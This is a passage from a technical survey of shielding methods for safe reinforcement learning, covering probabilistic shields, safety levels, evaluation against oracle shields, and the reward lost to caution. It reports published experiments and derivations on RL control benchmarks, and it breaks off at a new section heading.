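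For ν = 0.5, the MDP begins with a random step that leads to a left or a right branch, each with probability 0.5. On each branch the agent has one action that is certain to succeed and one that is certain to fail. (The start, the two branches, success and failure are the five states.) There are four deterministic policies:

| Action on the left | Action on the right | Failure probability | Within the limit? |
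|---|---|---|---|
| succeed | succeed | 0 | yes |
| fail | succeed | 0.5 | yes |
| succeed | fail | 0.5 | yes |
| fail | fail | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield has both properties and the agent follows the policy in the last row. On the left branch, the shield has two options.

1. **It blocks the failing action.** The policy in the second row produces the same history and the same proposal on this branch, so the shield changes that policy too. But its failure probability is only 0.5, so the shield isn't fully permissive.
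2. **It allows the failing action.** It must then block the failing action on the right, or every run would fail. On the right, however, the policy in the third row makes the same proposal after the same history. The shield changes this policy as well, even though it satisfies the limit.

Both options contradict the assumption, so no such shield exists. The limit applies to the average over the two branches, but the shield acts on one branch and has no information about what the agent would have done on the other. A perfect shield can exist when ν = 0, because a policy then satisfies the limit only if it never fails on either branch, and the shield can check each branch separately.

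The same example works for other limits if the probabilities in the first step are changed. For ν = 0.1, the first step leads to each branch with probability 0.05, straight to failure with probability 0.05, and straight to success otherwise. The total probability of failure is then exactly 0.1 if the agent fails on one branch and 0.15 if it fails on both.

The theorem concerns interference with policies, and the effect of that interference on reward depends on the task. Suppose the failing action gives a reward of 10 on the left and 3 on the right, while the succeeding actions give none. The best policy within the limit of 0.5 takes the failing action only on the left, for an average reward of 0.5 × 10 = 5. A shield that permits failure only on the left has no lasting loss. One that permits it only on the right allows an average reward of 1.5, a lasting loss of 3.5, and one that permits it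 on neither side loses the full 5. If the two rewards were swapped, the shield that permits failure only on the right would have no lasting loss, and the one that permits it only on the left would lose 3.5.

A perfect classical shield suits any reward function. But when the acceptable risk is above zero, a safe shield that only filters proposals may have to favour some policies over others, and its designer then needs to know which policies yield the most reward.

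### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues describe two shields that each retain one of the two strong properties. Both keep a running total along the current history, but they are based on opposite assumptions about the histories that did not occur.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It adds up the incurred risk by taking the difference between each choice's risk and the smallest risk available in that state, then multiplying that difference by the probability of reaching that point. The shield allows a choice as long as the total stays within a budget of ν minus the smallest failure probability achievable from the start.

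The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere else. It keeps a total, called the incurred safety, by adding up how much each choice has reduced the worst possible failure probability, again multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. The shield allows a risky choice only once this total reaches the worst possible failure probability from the start, minus ν.

In the three-stage example with ν = 0.2, suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at the first stage to choose between the bold and the cautious action.

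| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability before the choice | 0.1 at best | 0.271 at worst |
| Failure probability after it | 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145 | 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305 |
| Running total | incurred risk 0.045 | incurred safety 0.0405 |
| Compared with | a budget of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | a requirement of 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 |
| Decision | allow | block |

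Suppose, in the same example, that the agent is always bold at the second stage. The probability that it was bold at the first stage and survived is 0.45. In that case, the second choice adds 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0405 to the incurred risk, for a total of 0.0855. If it was cautious at the first stage, the total is 0.045 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09. The optimistic shield allows the bold choice in both cases because both totals are below the limit of 0.1. But the policy fails with probability 0.2305, because each total leaves out the extra risk on the other history.

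The pessimistic shield replaces the coin toss with the cautious action. This lowers the worst-case failure probability by 0.081, from 0.271 to 0.19, which meets the shield's requirement for allowing the bold action at the second stage. The run then fails with probability 0.19. But at the first stage the shield allows the bold action at most about 12% of the time, even if the agent is always cautious afterwards. If the bold action earns the most reward at that stage, this limit causes the operator a lasting loss of reward.

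The optimistic shield never changes a policy that satisfies the limit on failure probability, but it may let other policies exceed that limit. The pessimistic shield always enforces the limit, but it may also change policies that already satisfy it. In the two-branch MDP, the optimistic shield allows failure on both branches, so every run may fail, while the pessimistic shield allows failure on neither.

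### Building a shield from logs or during operation

Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, lie between these extremes. A saturated shield is safe for every policy, but allowing even one more policy would break that guarantee. In the two-branch MDP, one saturated shield allows failure only on the left and another only on the right. Others divide the risk, for example by allowing the failing action with probability up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right. Saturated shields always exist, but the paper gives no general algorithm for computing one directly. Heck and colleagues instead build up to one from an agent's behaviour.

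The construction starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the agent's proposals, each with the history that led to it. For each entry, it calculates the highest failure probability that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed this proposal. If that probability is at most ν, the construction adds the proposal to what the shield allows. Otherwise, the proposal stays blocked. The shield is safe after every addition. On the entries in the log, it also makes the same decisions as some saturated shield.

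In the two-branch MDP, whichever branch comes first in the log uses up the whole allowance, and the other stays blocked. With the rewards above, the order determines whether the lasting loss is 0 or 3.5. An operator with rough estimates of reward should therefore put the proposals with the highest reward relative to their risk first.

The same construction works without a log. The online version allows only the safest actions in the first episode, adds the agent's proposals to the shield when the episode ends, and uses the larger shield for the next one. Each episode therefore runs under a single shield that was already safe before the episode began. The drawback is that the shield blocks every risky proposal the first time it comes up.

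Updating within an episode would remove this delay but break the guarantee. Suppose the agent in the two-branch MDP proposes to fail on both branches. If the random step leads left, an immediate update allows failure there, because allowing failure on the left alone is safe. If it leads right, the update allows failure on the right for the same reason. Each shield is safe by itself, but the random step determines which one is used, so every episode ends in failure. When updates wait until the end of the episode, the shield for the next episode is fixed before its random step. If the first episode went left, all later ones allow failure only on the left, so each fails with probability 0.5.

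### Tests on four models

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on the slippery corridor, two drone delivery grids and a power management problem, in which a device has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The models had between 15 and about 87,000 states. Each ran with three agents (one trained for reward alone, one trained to prefer safe choices and one acting at random) and three limits, which makes 36 combinations. The offline shields came from logs of one million steps. These are some of the results for the agent trained for reward alone, with the failure probability first and the share of proposals allowed second, both in per cent:

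| Model and limit | Failure without a shield | Classical | Additive δ | Optimistic | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 10.1 / 21 | 10.0 / 20 | 10.0 / 20 |
| Corridor, 20% | 12.5 | 0 / 2 | 12.5 / 74 | 12.5 / 100 | 12.5 / 94 | 12.5 / 97 |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9 | 0 / 77 | 47.9 / 100 | 16.1 / 100 | 4.7 / 84 | 5.0 / 85 |
| Small drone grid, 20% | 24.0 | 0 / 21 | 24.0 / 100 | 24.2 / 100 | 16.0 / 54 | 20.0 / 66 |
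| Large drone grid, 20% | 91.2 | 0 / 16 | 13.9 / 92 | 58.6 / 97 | 19.7 / 73 | 20.0 / 74 |

The additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. It tended to block either nothing or as much as the classical shield, so it was hard to tune. The optimistic shield exceeded the limit in about half of them. In its worst result, the random agent on the large drone grid failed in 78.5% of runs at a limit of 1%. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly the same share of actions as the classical shield throughout.

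The figures for the optimistic and online shields come from simulated runs of 50 steps, so they apparently miss later failures. In the power management problem, the optimistic shield blocked almost nothing, yet its measured failure rate was only a third of the exact rate for the unshielded agent. The short runs matter less for the online shield, because there is a proof of its safety.

On the large drone grid, the additive δ-shield stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the constructed shields. Once an agent has finished learning, an operator can calculate its exact failure probability under such a shield and use the shield if that probability is acceptable. If the agent is still learning, the calculation gives no assurance about its later policies.

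Constructed shields also do poorly when the agent rarely repeats itself. For the random agent on the small drone grid with a limit of 20%, the offline shield allowed 72% of proposals, no more than the classical shield. A version that uses only the current state, not the history, allowed 81%, with a failure probability of 2.7%. It probably allowed more because each addition to it applies to many histories at once. On most other combinations, ignoring history made the shield stricter.

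The online shield required moderate computing resources. It handled between about 700 and 1,800 decisions a second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield, and needed up to 432 MB of additional memory. It slows down as episodes get longer. On the small drone grid, lengthening episodes from 10 to 200 steps reduced its speed from 2,200 to 300 decisions a second.

The experiments measure the share of allowed actions and not what the blocked ones are worth, so they don't establish the lasting loss.

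### Letting the agent divide the risk

A shield that filters proposals has to decide in advance which branch gets the risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leave this decision to the agent. They add a number to the state, the safety level q, which is the largest failure probability still permitted from that point on. A run starts with q = ν. At each step the agent chooses an action, or a probability for each of several actions, together with a new level for every state that might come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

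- The average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q.
- No new level is below the smallest failure probability achievable from that state.

A failure state always has level 1. If the new levels are upper bounds on the failure probability from each next state, then by the first condition, q is an upper bound on the failure probability from the current state. Working backwards to the start, we find that the failure probability of the run is at most ν. This holds for every policy the agent tries during training.

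In the two-branch MDP with ν = 0.5, the agent sets the levels before the random step. It can choose 1 on the left and 0 on the right, which permits failure only on the left, or the reverse. It cannot choose 1 on both, because the average would be 1, which exceeds ν. With the rewards above, the agent learns to put the risk on the left and earns 5, the most that any policy within the limit can earn.

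This works equally well in the three-stage example. With a limit of 0.2, an agent that is cautious at the first stage keeps the level at 0.2 and can take the bold action, which has a risk of 0.19, at the second. If it is bold first, the 0.1 risk of immediate failure uses half the limit. The level for the second stage can then be at most 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, so the agent has to be cautious nearly always.

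Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the shield uses the exact minimum failure probabilities, the best policy in this enlarged MDP earns as much as the best policy within the limit, so the lasting loss is zero. If the shield uses upper bounds instead, the loss shrinks to zero as the bounds tighten, as long as some policy has a failure probability strictly below ν.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns fixed filters for ordinary policies. An ordinary policy proposes only actions, so on the left branch a shield cannot distinguish a policy within the limit from one that would also fail on the right. An agent with safety levels commits to them before the random step, and the shield can enforce that commitment. The agent must therefore learn with the levels as part of its states and actions. An already trained agent that proposes only actions still needs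 one of the constructed shields.

The additional choices can make learning slower. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm, on five small problems and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded agent stayed within the limits on failure probability, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%, throughout training. In four grid problems where a run can earn at most 1, it ended at or close to 1, so the shield can have caused almost no lasting loss of reward. It learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO on most problems and much more slowly on the two where it had to find a safe way past lava. CPO and a version of PPO with a penalty for violations learned to satisfy the constraint but earned less reward.

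The method needs to know how the system can fail. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) removes this requirement and limits the expected discounted cost instead of the failure probability. Discounting gives late accidents less weight, so the two limits can differ substantially. The agent learns a cost critic, which estimates the smallest expected cost after each action. If a proposed mixture of actions would exceed the remaining budget, the shield mixes in just enough of the action with the lowest estimated cost to stay within it. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 0.3, the proposed mixture has an expected cost of 0.5, and the safest action has an expected cost of 0.1. The shield gives the safest action a weight of one half, which lowers the expected cost to 0.3.

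The guarantee is only as good as the critic. If Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions, and γ is the discount factor for costs, then

expected cost ≤ starting budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the bound, so a starting budget of 10 guarantees a cost of at most 12. An error of 0.1 adds 20. An operator who knew Δ, the largest error, could compensate by starting with a smaller budget, but Δ is usually unknown for a neural network. It is also likely to be higher early in training, when the agent has little data.

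The proof that ProSh comes close to the best safe policy covers only deterministic environments. In ProSh, the agent sets a budget for each action, and a fixed rule passes the surplus on equally to all possible next states. In the two-branch MDP, again without discounting, both branches therefore get a budget of 0.5, and the agent can take the failing action half the time in each branch. It earns 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.25 instead of 5, and this loss of 1.75 remains even with a perfect critic. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that a learned function could guide this allocation in future work.

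ProSh was tested on six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three random seeds each. It stayed below the cost limit throughout on the two running tasks, and after a few steps on the two Circle tasks. On the two Goal tasks, its average cost was within the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it. PPO-Saute, which requires each individual run to stay within its budget, was safe on both Goal tasks but earned almost no reward. On the Goal task with the simpler Point robot, CPO and another constrained learner, FOCOPS, earned more reward than ProSh but exceeded the limit, so some of their advantage may be reward that no safe policy could earn.

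## Measuring what a shield costs in training

When a shielded agent earns less than a competitor, the cause may be the safety limit, the shield or unfinished learning, and the reward curve alone doesn't show which. A designer with a simulator can tell these causes apart by training the same algorithm under three conditions and testing each policy with the shield on and off.

### The test procedure

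The three agents differ only in their shield. One trains without a shield, one with the shield the designer intends to use (the working shield), and one with an oracle shield, which the designer computes from the simulator's true model.

1. **Fix the requirement.** State the constraint and the episode length before training, because both affect which policy is best.
2. **Train the three agents.** Use the same algorithm, settings and number of steps, and repeat each run with at least five random seeds.
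3. **Sweep the threshold.** Train more agents behind the working shield at several risk limits, and at several look-ahead lengths if the shield checks only a fixed number of steps.
4. **Evaluate with the shield on and off.** Freeze each policy and run it on the same test episodes, once behind the working shield and once without it. Run the oracle-trained agent behind the oracle shield as well.
5. **Report three figures.** These are the average return, the share of episodes with a violation (during training as well as afterwards), and the intervention rate, meaning the share of steps at which the shield overrides the agent.

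A pre-shield never overrides an action, so the designer can instead record how much probability the policy would give to blocked actions if they were available.

| Difference in return | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Agent trained and tested without a shield, minus oracle-trained agent behind the oracle shield | Price of the constraint, V(free) − V(safe) |
| Oracle-trained agent behind the oracle shield, minus the best return of any agent behind the working shield | Lasting loss, V(safe) − V(shielded) |
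| Best return of any agent behind the working shield, minus the shield-trained agent's return in each training episode, summed | Regret of learning within the shield |
| Shield-trained agent behind the working shield, minus agent trained without a shield behind the same shield | Gain from training with the shield in place |
| Shield-trained agent with the shield on, minus the same agent with it off | How much the policy relies on the shield |

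The lasting loss is the easiest of these to get wrong. Apart from sampling error, no policy running behind the working shield can have a return above V(shielded), so the best estimate of V(shielded) is the highest return measured behind that shield, whichever agent achieved it. Suppose the shield-trained agent gets a return of 60 behind the working shield, while the oracle-trained agent gets 75 behind the same shield and 80 behind its own. The lasting loss is then about 5 (80 minus 75), and the other 15 (75 minus 60) is a failure of learning.

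All these figures come from learned policies, which may fall short of the best ones. If doubling the training time changes a difference much, that difference is still partly due to unfinished learning. The oracle shield can also cause a lasting loss when the acceptable risk is above zero, because no filter can then be safe for every policy and let every safe policy through. The test would then overestimate the loss due to the constraint and underestimate the lasting loss due to shielding.

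The threshold sweep shows how much safety is lost for more reward. If a looser threshold raises the return while violations stay within the operator's limit, the stricter shield was lowering the return more than the safety requirement made necessary. If the return rises only once violations exceed the limit, a safe agent could not have earned the extra reward.

### A comparison with an oracle

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, compares all three kinds of agent in five small environments, with 100 runs for each configuration. Its working shield is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. The algorithm estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each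 state.

In the gravity environment, the agent collects rewards at a series of checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in. The later checkpoints are riskier.

| Agent | Final reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Oracle shield | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive shield, 100-step look-ahead | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Adaptive shield, 75-step look-ahead | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| Adaptive shield, 50-step look-ahead | 19.36 | 13.2% |

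The constraint accounts for a gap of about 30.35 − 19.86 = 10.5. The remaining gap of 19.86 − 8.27 = 11.6 combines the lasting loss with unfinished learning. Separating the two would require running the oracle-trained agent behind the adaptive shield.

Shortening the look-ahead makes the shield more permissive, but it isn't a good way to recover this reward. With a look-ahead of 50 steps, the agent earns nearly as much reward as the oracle-shielded agent but has about three times as many unsafe episodes, which means that much of this risk was unnecessary.

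The crossroads environment isolates the reward lost to the safety constraint. The agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, each 100 steps long. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, it took the risky road and earned a reward of 9.57, but 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With a look-ahead of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and earned 5.12, with no unsafe episodes. An operator who requires safety cannot recover the difference of 4.45, because these are the only two roads.

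### No feedback on blocked actions

An agent that never executes a dangerous action never observes its consequences. Its value estimate for that action may stay at an optimistic initial guess, so it keeps proposing the action. This may not reduce performance while the shield is on, but the policy becomes dangerous once the shield is off.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested this in 2022 on a two-player version of the game Snake. A player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the opponent crash. The shield blocked actions that risked a collision. It also tested "informed" shields, which gave the agent a penalty of 100 for every blocked action, even though the agent never carried out the action.

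One experiment used rewards that encouraged the agent to cut off its opponent, which meant getting dangerously close. After 270,000 training steps, each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 behind a strict one:

| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Plain shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, strict | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, lenient | 741 | 925 |

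With the shield on, the four agents did about equally well. The largest difference, 19 wins, is only about 1.5 standard errors, so training behind a shield caused no measurable loss for an agent that keeps its shield. With the shield off, the penalties made up for some of the missing knowledge, but every shield-trained agent won fewer games than the one trained without a shield. The paper suggests that the penalties were hard to learn from because they applied to actions that might lead to a collision later, rather than actions that directly caused one.

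An earlier experiment in the same paper shows why the comparison with the shield on and off is needed. A simpler agent trained with a shield won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, while one trained without a shield won 54. Because only the first agent had a shield during the test, the result cannot separate the shield's effect on learning from the collisions it prevented during the test.

Removing a shield gradually gives the agent a chance to learn what it missed. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, studied agents that receive incomplete information about their surroundings. The shield was active for the first 1,000 episodes. After that, the researchers either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. They counted violations over 5,000 episodes and averaged them across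 six tasks:

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

While the shield is being gradually removed, the agent occasionally carries out a forbidden action and receives the penalty, but the shield still prevents most mistakes. The Snake agents had no such period of further learning before they were tested without a shield. Because of the 27 violations during learning, gradual removal still doesn't meet a hard constraint.

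### Policies that learned without the shield

Adding the shield only at deployment has the opposite drawback. The agent has learned from the consequences of dangerous actions, but not how to earn reward when the shield replaces those actions. The signs are a high intervention rate and a lower return with the shield on than off. In Snake, the agent trained without a shield won 43 more games with the shield on, so the mismatch did no visible harm there.

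Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, trained a policy without the shield in a learned simulator and used the shield whenever the agent acted in the real environment. In the simulator, an unsafe step ended the run, so the agent earned no further reward. At the end of training, the policy was still unsafe by itself and needed the shield to prevent violations.

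The test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with an 11-dimensional state, shows why the intervention rate matters. The shielded agent was safe in every run and earned a return of 1,000, the most it could get for staying upright for the full 1,000 steps. But the shield intervened at every step, so the fallback controller earned all of the reward and the learned policy never acted. Someone who looked only at return and violations would have judged the agent successful.

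### Corrections that bias the learning signal

Pranger and Könighofer warn that a post-shield can bias learning when it corrects an agent's actions. Policy-gradient methods are especially prone to this bias because they adjust the probability of each action according to the reward that followed it.

Suppose the shield rejects unsafe proposals and the agent draws again until it proposes an allowed action. The algorithm records only the executed action. At one decision, the policy gives a probability of 0.5 to a blocked action and 0.25 to each of two allowed actions. Both allowed actions earn −1, so the agent has nothing to learn here. But each update lowers the probability of the allowed action just taken. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the blocked action becomes more likely on average, and the shield has to reject more and more proposals. If the allowed actions earned +1, the blocked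 action would become less likely on average.

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let Z be the probability that the policy π proposes an allowed action, J the average reward of the shielded agent, and B the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from each reward. The agent executes an allowed action a with probability π(a)/Z, and the logarithm of this is log π(a) − log Z. An algorithm that uses only log π(a) leaves out the second part, so

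expected update = correct update + (J − B) × gradient of log Z.

The bias disappears if B equals J. Many algorithms use a learned estimate of the state's value as the baseline, so the bias should be largest early in training, when that estimate is poor. A designer can remove it by calculating the gradient from the probabilities the agent actually follows, π(a)/Z. With a pre-shield, an algorithm that supports action masks does this automatically. The masks set the probability of blocked actions to zero and rescale the others.

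Training in the filtered MDP of Oh and colleagues also avoids the bias when a post-shield has a fixed replacement rule. An intervention rate that rises while the return stays flat is a reason to check which action the training code records.

### Fallbacks that undo progress

A fallback policy that only restores safety can repeatedly take the agent away from its goal. In Carr and colleagues' Refuel task, for example, a rover has to cross a 6-by-6 grid from corner to corner without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy, and it has only noisy information about its position and battery. Just before the rover could get too far from a recharging station, the shield makes it turn back and recharge, so it may need several attempts to reach the goal.

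In very short episodes, the unshielded agent did better. It often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while the shielded agent never got there. In longer episodes, the difference faded.

This result shows that episode length can reverse the ranking of two agents, so a test with longer episodes than the agent will have in operation may hide a serious loss. It doesn't establish a lasting loss. If no safe policy can reach the goal in 13 steps, the reward lost at that length is due to the constraint.

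Goodall and Belardinelli's shield has a fallback of the same kind. The shield accepts a proposed action only if the fallback controller could, with high probability, bring the system back to a small safe set within a fixed number of steps. Otherwise, the fallback takes over and steers the system towards a resting point. Model predictive shielding (MPS), the basic version of this idea, makes the same check with a known model of the system.

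Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues presented dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS) in 2024. According to Pranger and Könighofer, it replaces the fixed fallback with a planner that optimizes safety and task progress together. For example, a vehicle approaching an obstacle could steer around it towards the goal, whereas a fixed fallback would just brake.

Looking further ahead makes such a planner less dependent on its estimate of later rewards. Suppose the planner has an exact model, compares all safe plans of n steps, and adds an estimate of the reward obtainable from each plan's final state. If the estimates are wrong by at most e, discounting reduces their effect on each plan's total to at most γⁿe. The planner could overrate one plan by this amount and underrate another by the same amount, so

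loss from choosing the wrong plan ≤ 2γⁿe.

With γ = 0.9 and e = 10, the bound is 7.0 for a planning horizon of 10 steps and 2.4 for 20. The bound falls exponentially as the horizon grows. But the number of possible plans also grows exponentially, and a real planner can search only some of them.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with both methods on ten tasks, with five runs each. They also included CPO, which limits only the expected cost. These are the average returns on five of the tasks:

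| Task | Shield with learned model | MPS | DMPS | CPO (safety probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with target speed | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (0.980) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.995) |
| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (0.939) |
| Obstacle 4 | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (0.924) |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (0.976) |

DMPS had a higher average return than MPS on six of the ten tasks, the same on three and a lower one on mountain car. These results support planned recovery, but the evidence for a large gain is weak. On the second obstacle task, for example, DMPS leads by 22 points with a standard error of about 14.

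The new shield was safe in every run at the end of training. Among the methods without violations, it had the highest return on seven of the ten tasks, including two ties, even though MPS and DMPS had the advantage of exact models and environments without noise. The new shield did allow some violations early in training, before its model was accurate enough.

On the cart-pole task, the agent earns reward for moving at a set speed while balancing a pole. The shielded agents earned far less than CPO, probably in part because their fallback steers the cart towards a standstill. Some of CPO's return may also depend on unsafe behaviour, and comparing CPO with an oracle-shielded agent would show how much.

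### When shields speed up learning

Shielding can also reduce regret during learning, because an agent that doesn't crash has more time to find the goal. In a maze with hidden traps, Carr and colleagues found that an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but reached the goal after about 47 with one. In another of their tasks, where the agent has to escape from a faster robot, a random agent reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. The shield improved the trained agent only slightly in this second task, because there was rarely a harmful action to block.

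Pranger and Könighofer saw similar benefits in MiniGridSafe, a set of grid environments they released in June 2026. In one, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and has a 0.1 probability of slipping north or south, depending on the tile's tilt. They trained agents with shields at risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and without a shield, for five runs each. Both shielded agents earned high reward early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in.

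In a second environment, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The shield treated the opponent as if it would always make the most dangerous move. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one still earned little reward and was caught throughout training.

These experiments show that good shields can help learning, but they test the shield in an easy case. MiniGridSafe generates the shield's model directly from the environment, so the working shield has the same information as an oracle. An operator who has to estimate or simplify the model can expect a less favourable result.

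### Shields that change during training

An adaptive shield can become less cautious as data accumulate, which reduces an otherwise lasting loss of reward. But each update also changes the problem the agent is learning to solve. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding*, reward fell at updates in three of the five environments, then recovered as the agent adjusted. The first update, after 1,000 episodes, had the largest effect. Until then, the shield had classified nearly every action as too risky and had mostly fallen back on allowing only those closest in risk to the safest one.

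Updating more often can help or hurt. Each cell gives the final reward and the share of unsafe episodes:

| Episodes between updates | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 / 9.7% | 78.71 / 5.4% | −2.32 / 0.0% |
| 500 | −10.46 / 11.0% | 84.78 / 4.1% | 2.95 / 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.27 / 4.5% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 8.27 / 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 6.17 / 3.7% | 54.40 / 3.6% | 11.02 / 3.5% |
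| 2,000 | 6.06 / 4.0% | 57.93 / 3.6% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

In the antlion environment, where an ant has to get past a predator, updating every 250 or 500 episodes made the agent less successful and less safe. In sinkholes, where the agent chooses among several goals and avoids holes, updating every 500 episodes gave the highest reward. In gravity, waiting 1,500 episodes instead of 1,000 raised the reward by 2.75 and slightly reduced the number of unsafe episodes, so that part of the gap to the oracle came from the timing of the updates.

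A cautious adaptive shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would make the shield less cautious. It blocks an unfamiliar action because the risk estimate is uncertain, and the estimate stays uncertain because the agent never tries the action. Repeated visits to a familiar route narrow the intervals around its estimated risk and make it look safer than the alternatives. In the aircraft environment, where the agent has to avoid another plane, this kept some agents on an imperfect route even though a safer one may have existed.

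To get around this, the adaptive method has the agent pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of steps. When the researchers restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agents in antlion and gravity failed to find better routes. During training, the agent may therefore take an action known to be unsafe, so the method doesn't satisfy a hard constraint. An operator who needs a hard constraint has to collect the missing data in a simulator or under separate safeguards.

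### When to keep, relax or rebuild a shield

If the working shield and the oracle shield give nearly the same return, the operator should keep the working shield and put further effort into learning. Under a hard constraint, the shield stays on after training even if the policy passes a test without it.

Relaxing the threshold makes sense when the sweep shows that a looser one increases reward while keeping violations within the limit. If the shield covers events that are unfortunate but tolerable, removing it gradually is also an option. A large reduction in achievable reward from the constraint itself is not by itself a reason to relax the shield, because the extra reward would come from behaviour the operator has ruled out.

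If the gap to the oracle is large, the shield needs a better model or a larger safe set. Rebuilding it during training takes work, and the agent also loses reward while it adapts. If the work and the lost reward together equal 600 in reward, and the new shield adds 2 per episode, the operator needs more than 300 further episodes to benefit. Combining several improvements into one update is usually better. The shield then has to stay fixed until the agent has recovered and the result can be measured.

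A shield also needs rebuilding when the environment breaks one of its assumptions, even if the return looks good. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present. The original shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together, so it has no defined response if they do.

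The method of Georgescu and colleagues monitors the shield's assumptions and pauses the agent when one fails. It first weakens the assumptions to fit what happened and checks whether a shield can still guarantee everything the original one did. If not, it also weakens the guarantees and builds a new shield. They report near-optimal reward and full compliance with the specification in tests on the mine pump and the Atari game Seaquest. A weaker guarantee is a different safety requirement, so an operator should approve it before the agent resumes, and measure the reward lost to the constraint and the lasting loss again from scratch.

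## Choosing a safe learner for one-step decisions

A designer with a simulator can measure how much reward an agent loses to caution before deploying it. A clinic that compares treatments, or a company that compares web pages, usually has no such simulator and has to learn the harm and reward of each choice from its own patients or customers. The simplest model of this situation is a bandit, in which a bad choice does its harm at once and cannot trap the learner in a worse state. Caution then reduces reward only because the learner spends rounds on a mediocre baseline.

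### How caution becomes regret

Suppose the expected cost of every round must stay at or below a threshold τ. The baseline costs τ − d, where d is the initial margin. Another action, the candidate, promises more reward. Its estimated cost is exactly τ, with confidence width w, so its true cost could be as high as τ + w. If the learner plays the baseline with probability p and the candidate otherwise, the expected cost is at most

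p(τ − d) + (1 − p)(τ + w).

This stays at or below τ if p is at least w/(d + w). With d = 0.2 and w = 0.1, the learner has to play the baseline in one round in three. When w falls to 0.01, one round in 21 is enough.

Confidence widths usually shrink with the square root of the number of observations. If w = 1/√t in round t, then p is less than 1/(d√t), and adding this up over T rounds gives

expected baseline rounds ≤ (1/d) × (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T) ≤ 2√T/d.

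For T = 10,000, that is 1,000 rounds with a margin of 0.2 and 4,000 with a margin of 0.05. In each of these rounds, the learner loses the difference in reward between the candidate and the baseline. If the difference is 0.3, the total loss from caution is at most 300 in the first case and 1,200 in the second.

The calculation assumes that the width shrinks in every round, but a learner that plays the baseline usually finds out nothing about the candidate. The bound survives this correction. Since p/(1 − p) = w/d, each play of the candidate comes with w/d plays of the baseline on average. If the width is 1/√n after n plays of the candidate, N plays require about 2√N/d baseline rounds, and N cannot exceed T. Solving N + 2√N/d = T for 10,000 rounds gives these figures:

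| Margin d | Bound 2√T/d | Baseline rounds with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,000 | about 950 |
| 0.05 | 4,000 | about 3,300 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | about 8,300 |

With a margin of 0.01, the bound is larger than the number of rounds, and the learner does in fact spend 83% of its time on the baseline. Over a million rounds, this share would fall to about 18%. Regret is sublinear in both cases, but an operator with only 10,000 decisions would gain little from learning. The bound is uninformative whenever d is below 2/√T.

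### Keeping total reward close to the baseline's

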